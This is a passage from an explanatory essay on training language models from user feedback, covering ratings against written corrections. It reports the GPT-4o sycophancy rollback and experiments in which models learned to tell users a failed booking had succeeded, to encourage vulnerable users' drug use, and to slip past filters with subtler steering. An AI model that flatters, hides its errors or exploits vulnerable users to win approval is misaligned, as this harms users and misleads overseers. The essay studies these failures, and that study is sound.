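One option is to treat the next token as the action, as self-distillation does. The direction then comes from the changes in token probabilities. When a user asked for an email in a formal, professional tone, Kleine Buening and colleagues found strongly negative values for "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". Nobody had to define a scale of formality, because the model had already learned from other texts which words are informal.

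Another option is to treat the whole text as the action and the comment as defining a set of acceptable texts, as CLIC does with robot corrections. Suppose 40% of a model's drafts are 300 words long, 30% are 200 words, 20% are 100 words and 10% are 10 words. If the user says "shorter" about a 300-word draft, ruling out that length and rescaling the rest gives 50% for 200 words, 33% for 100 words and 17% for 10 words. CLIC's target for robots has this form. A target that Korbak and colleagues describe for language models that must never produce a curse word is a second exact match between the two fields, since it takes the starting model's probabilities, removes the forbidden texts and rescales the rest.

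*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-Based Optimizers* (Nie, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which language models used feedback to improve solutions over several rounds, without any change to the models' parameters. The tasks ranged from maximising mathematical functions to refining prompts for poems. The models improved their solutions more reliably when the feedback included which way to change them.

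Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests go further because the model keeps what it learns. After training with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, a 4-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original model did with a full description of the user in its prompt. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the user and judged the results, so it is less certain how well this works with people's vaguer comments.

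Users' comments can also become outdated for language models. In the tests on real messages, the comments were about older models' answers. A new model that already writes briefly might become too terse if it learned from a comment asking for shorter answers, much as D-COACH pulls a steering angle back towards an outdated target.

### When the teacher sees only the end result

TAMER uses a teacher's reaction time to work out which movement earned the praise. With a language model, a thumbs-up comes after the whole response, so its timing doesn't show which of several hundred tokens earned it. Ordinary DPO raises or lowers the probability of the response as a whole. DAgger's approach, which is still used in on-policy distillation, has carried over better than methods that rely on the timing of praise.

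Users often can't tell whether an answer is right, which is a harder problem. Advise assumes that the teacher's reliability, C, stays the same whatever the agent does. But training a language model on approval favors responses that people approve of, including wrong ones whose errors they miss, so the teacher becomes less reliable as training goes on.

The RLHF formula shows how this can happen. Suppose users approve of 90% of right answers, 5% of obviously wrong ones and 95% of convincing wrong ones, which sound more confident. If the approval rate is the reward, the best policy changes with β as follows:

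| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 86% | 45% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Approval | 52% | 91% | 93% |

A moderate amount of training removes most of the errors. More training brings them back in a form that users like better, and the approval rate rises throughout. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence of this from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

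### What has gone wrong with learning from users?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the other changes included the use of memory and fresher data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

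OpenAI missed the problem even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It gave more weight to the automated tests, which generally looked good, and to the small group of users who tried the update and seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting whether the model has learned to please them too much.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy for agents that farm praise, which was to consider only the praise for the next action. That remedy requires a teacher who considers an action's later effects before praising it, and a user who enjoys being agreed with may not do so.

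Williams and colleagues deliberately produced more extreme behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the error. Users reacted badly to hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

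In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging such behavior, and the background information on these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and kept giving the others appropriate advice. The results also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model looked no worse than the original. An average over all users would hide such a problem, just as a single value of C hides mistakes concentrated in one part of a task.

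Two safeguards had limited success. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model replaced lies with subtler attempts to steer the user away from booking.

These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same tendency. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit a minority of vulnerable users if the feedback rewards it, but it doesn't show how many real users would give such feedback.

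### Would corrections avoid these failures?

Users who correct a model have to say what should change, which makes it harder for the model to earn approval by being agreeable. If a user writes "stop flattering me and tell me what's wrong with the plan", self-distillation can lower the probability of the flattering words. A thumbs-down on the same answer might be about its length. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this, because its testers' remarks contained a warning that was missing from the thumbs ratings and usage figures. But those testers were experienced specialists, and even they had not named sycophancy as the problem.

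The booking task shows the limit of this argument. A user who believes the ticket is booked sees nothing to correct. If an algorithm also counts the absence of corrections or edits as approval, a model can improve its record by hiding its mistakes, just as it can with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Corrections are no safer than ratings when a user knowingly asks for something that is bad for them. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement could also write "be more supportive", which would tell the model more precisely how to comply. After 200 interactions with one simulated user, Kleine Buening and colleagues' model won more than 95% of comparisons with its original version. Adapting that quickly helps a user who wants shorter emails, but it is dangerous when the user wants support for a delusion. Satisfied replies also produced strong training signals in their tests, so a model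 that learns from messages can still be rewarded for pleasing people.

Neither study compares the two kinds of feedback, since Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on messages. A fair test would give the same vulnerable users a rating button in one condition and a text box in the other. It would also include errors that the users can't see.

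Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt could include principles for interpreting a comment, such as following requests about style but not requests to hide risks. This is possible because the model reads the comment before it re-scores its answer, and a thumbs-up does not offer the same protection. The model would have to apply those principles reliably, even to comments designed to get around them. In the booking task, a filter with a similar purpose stopped the obvious lies but missed the subtler manipulation.
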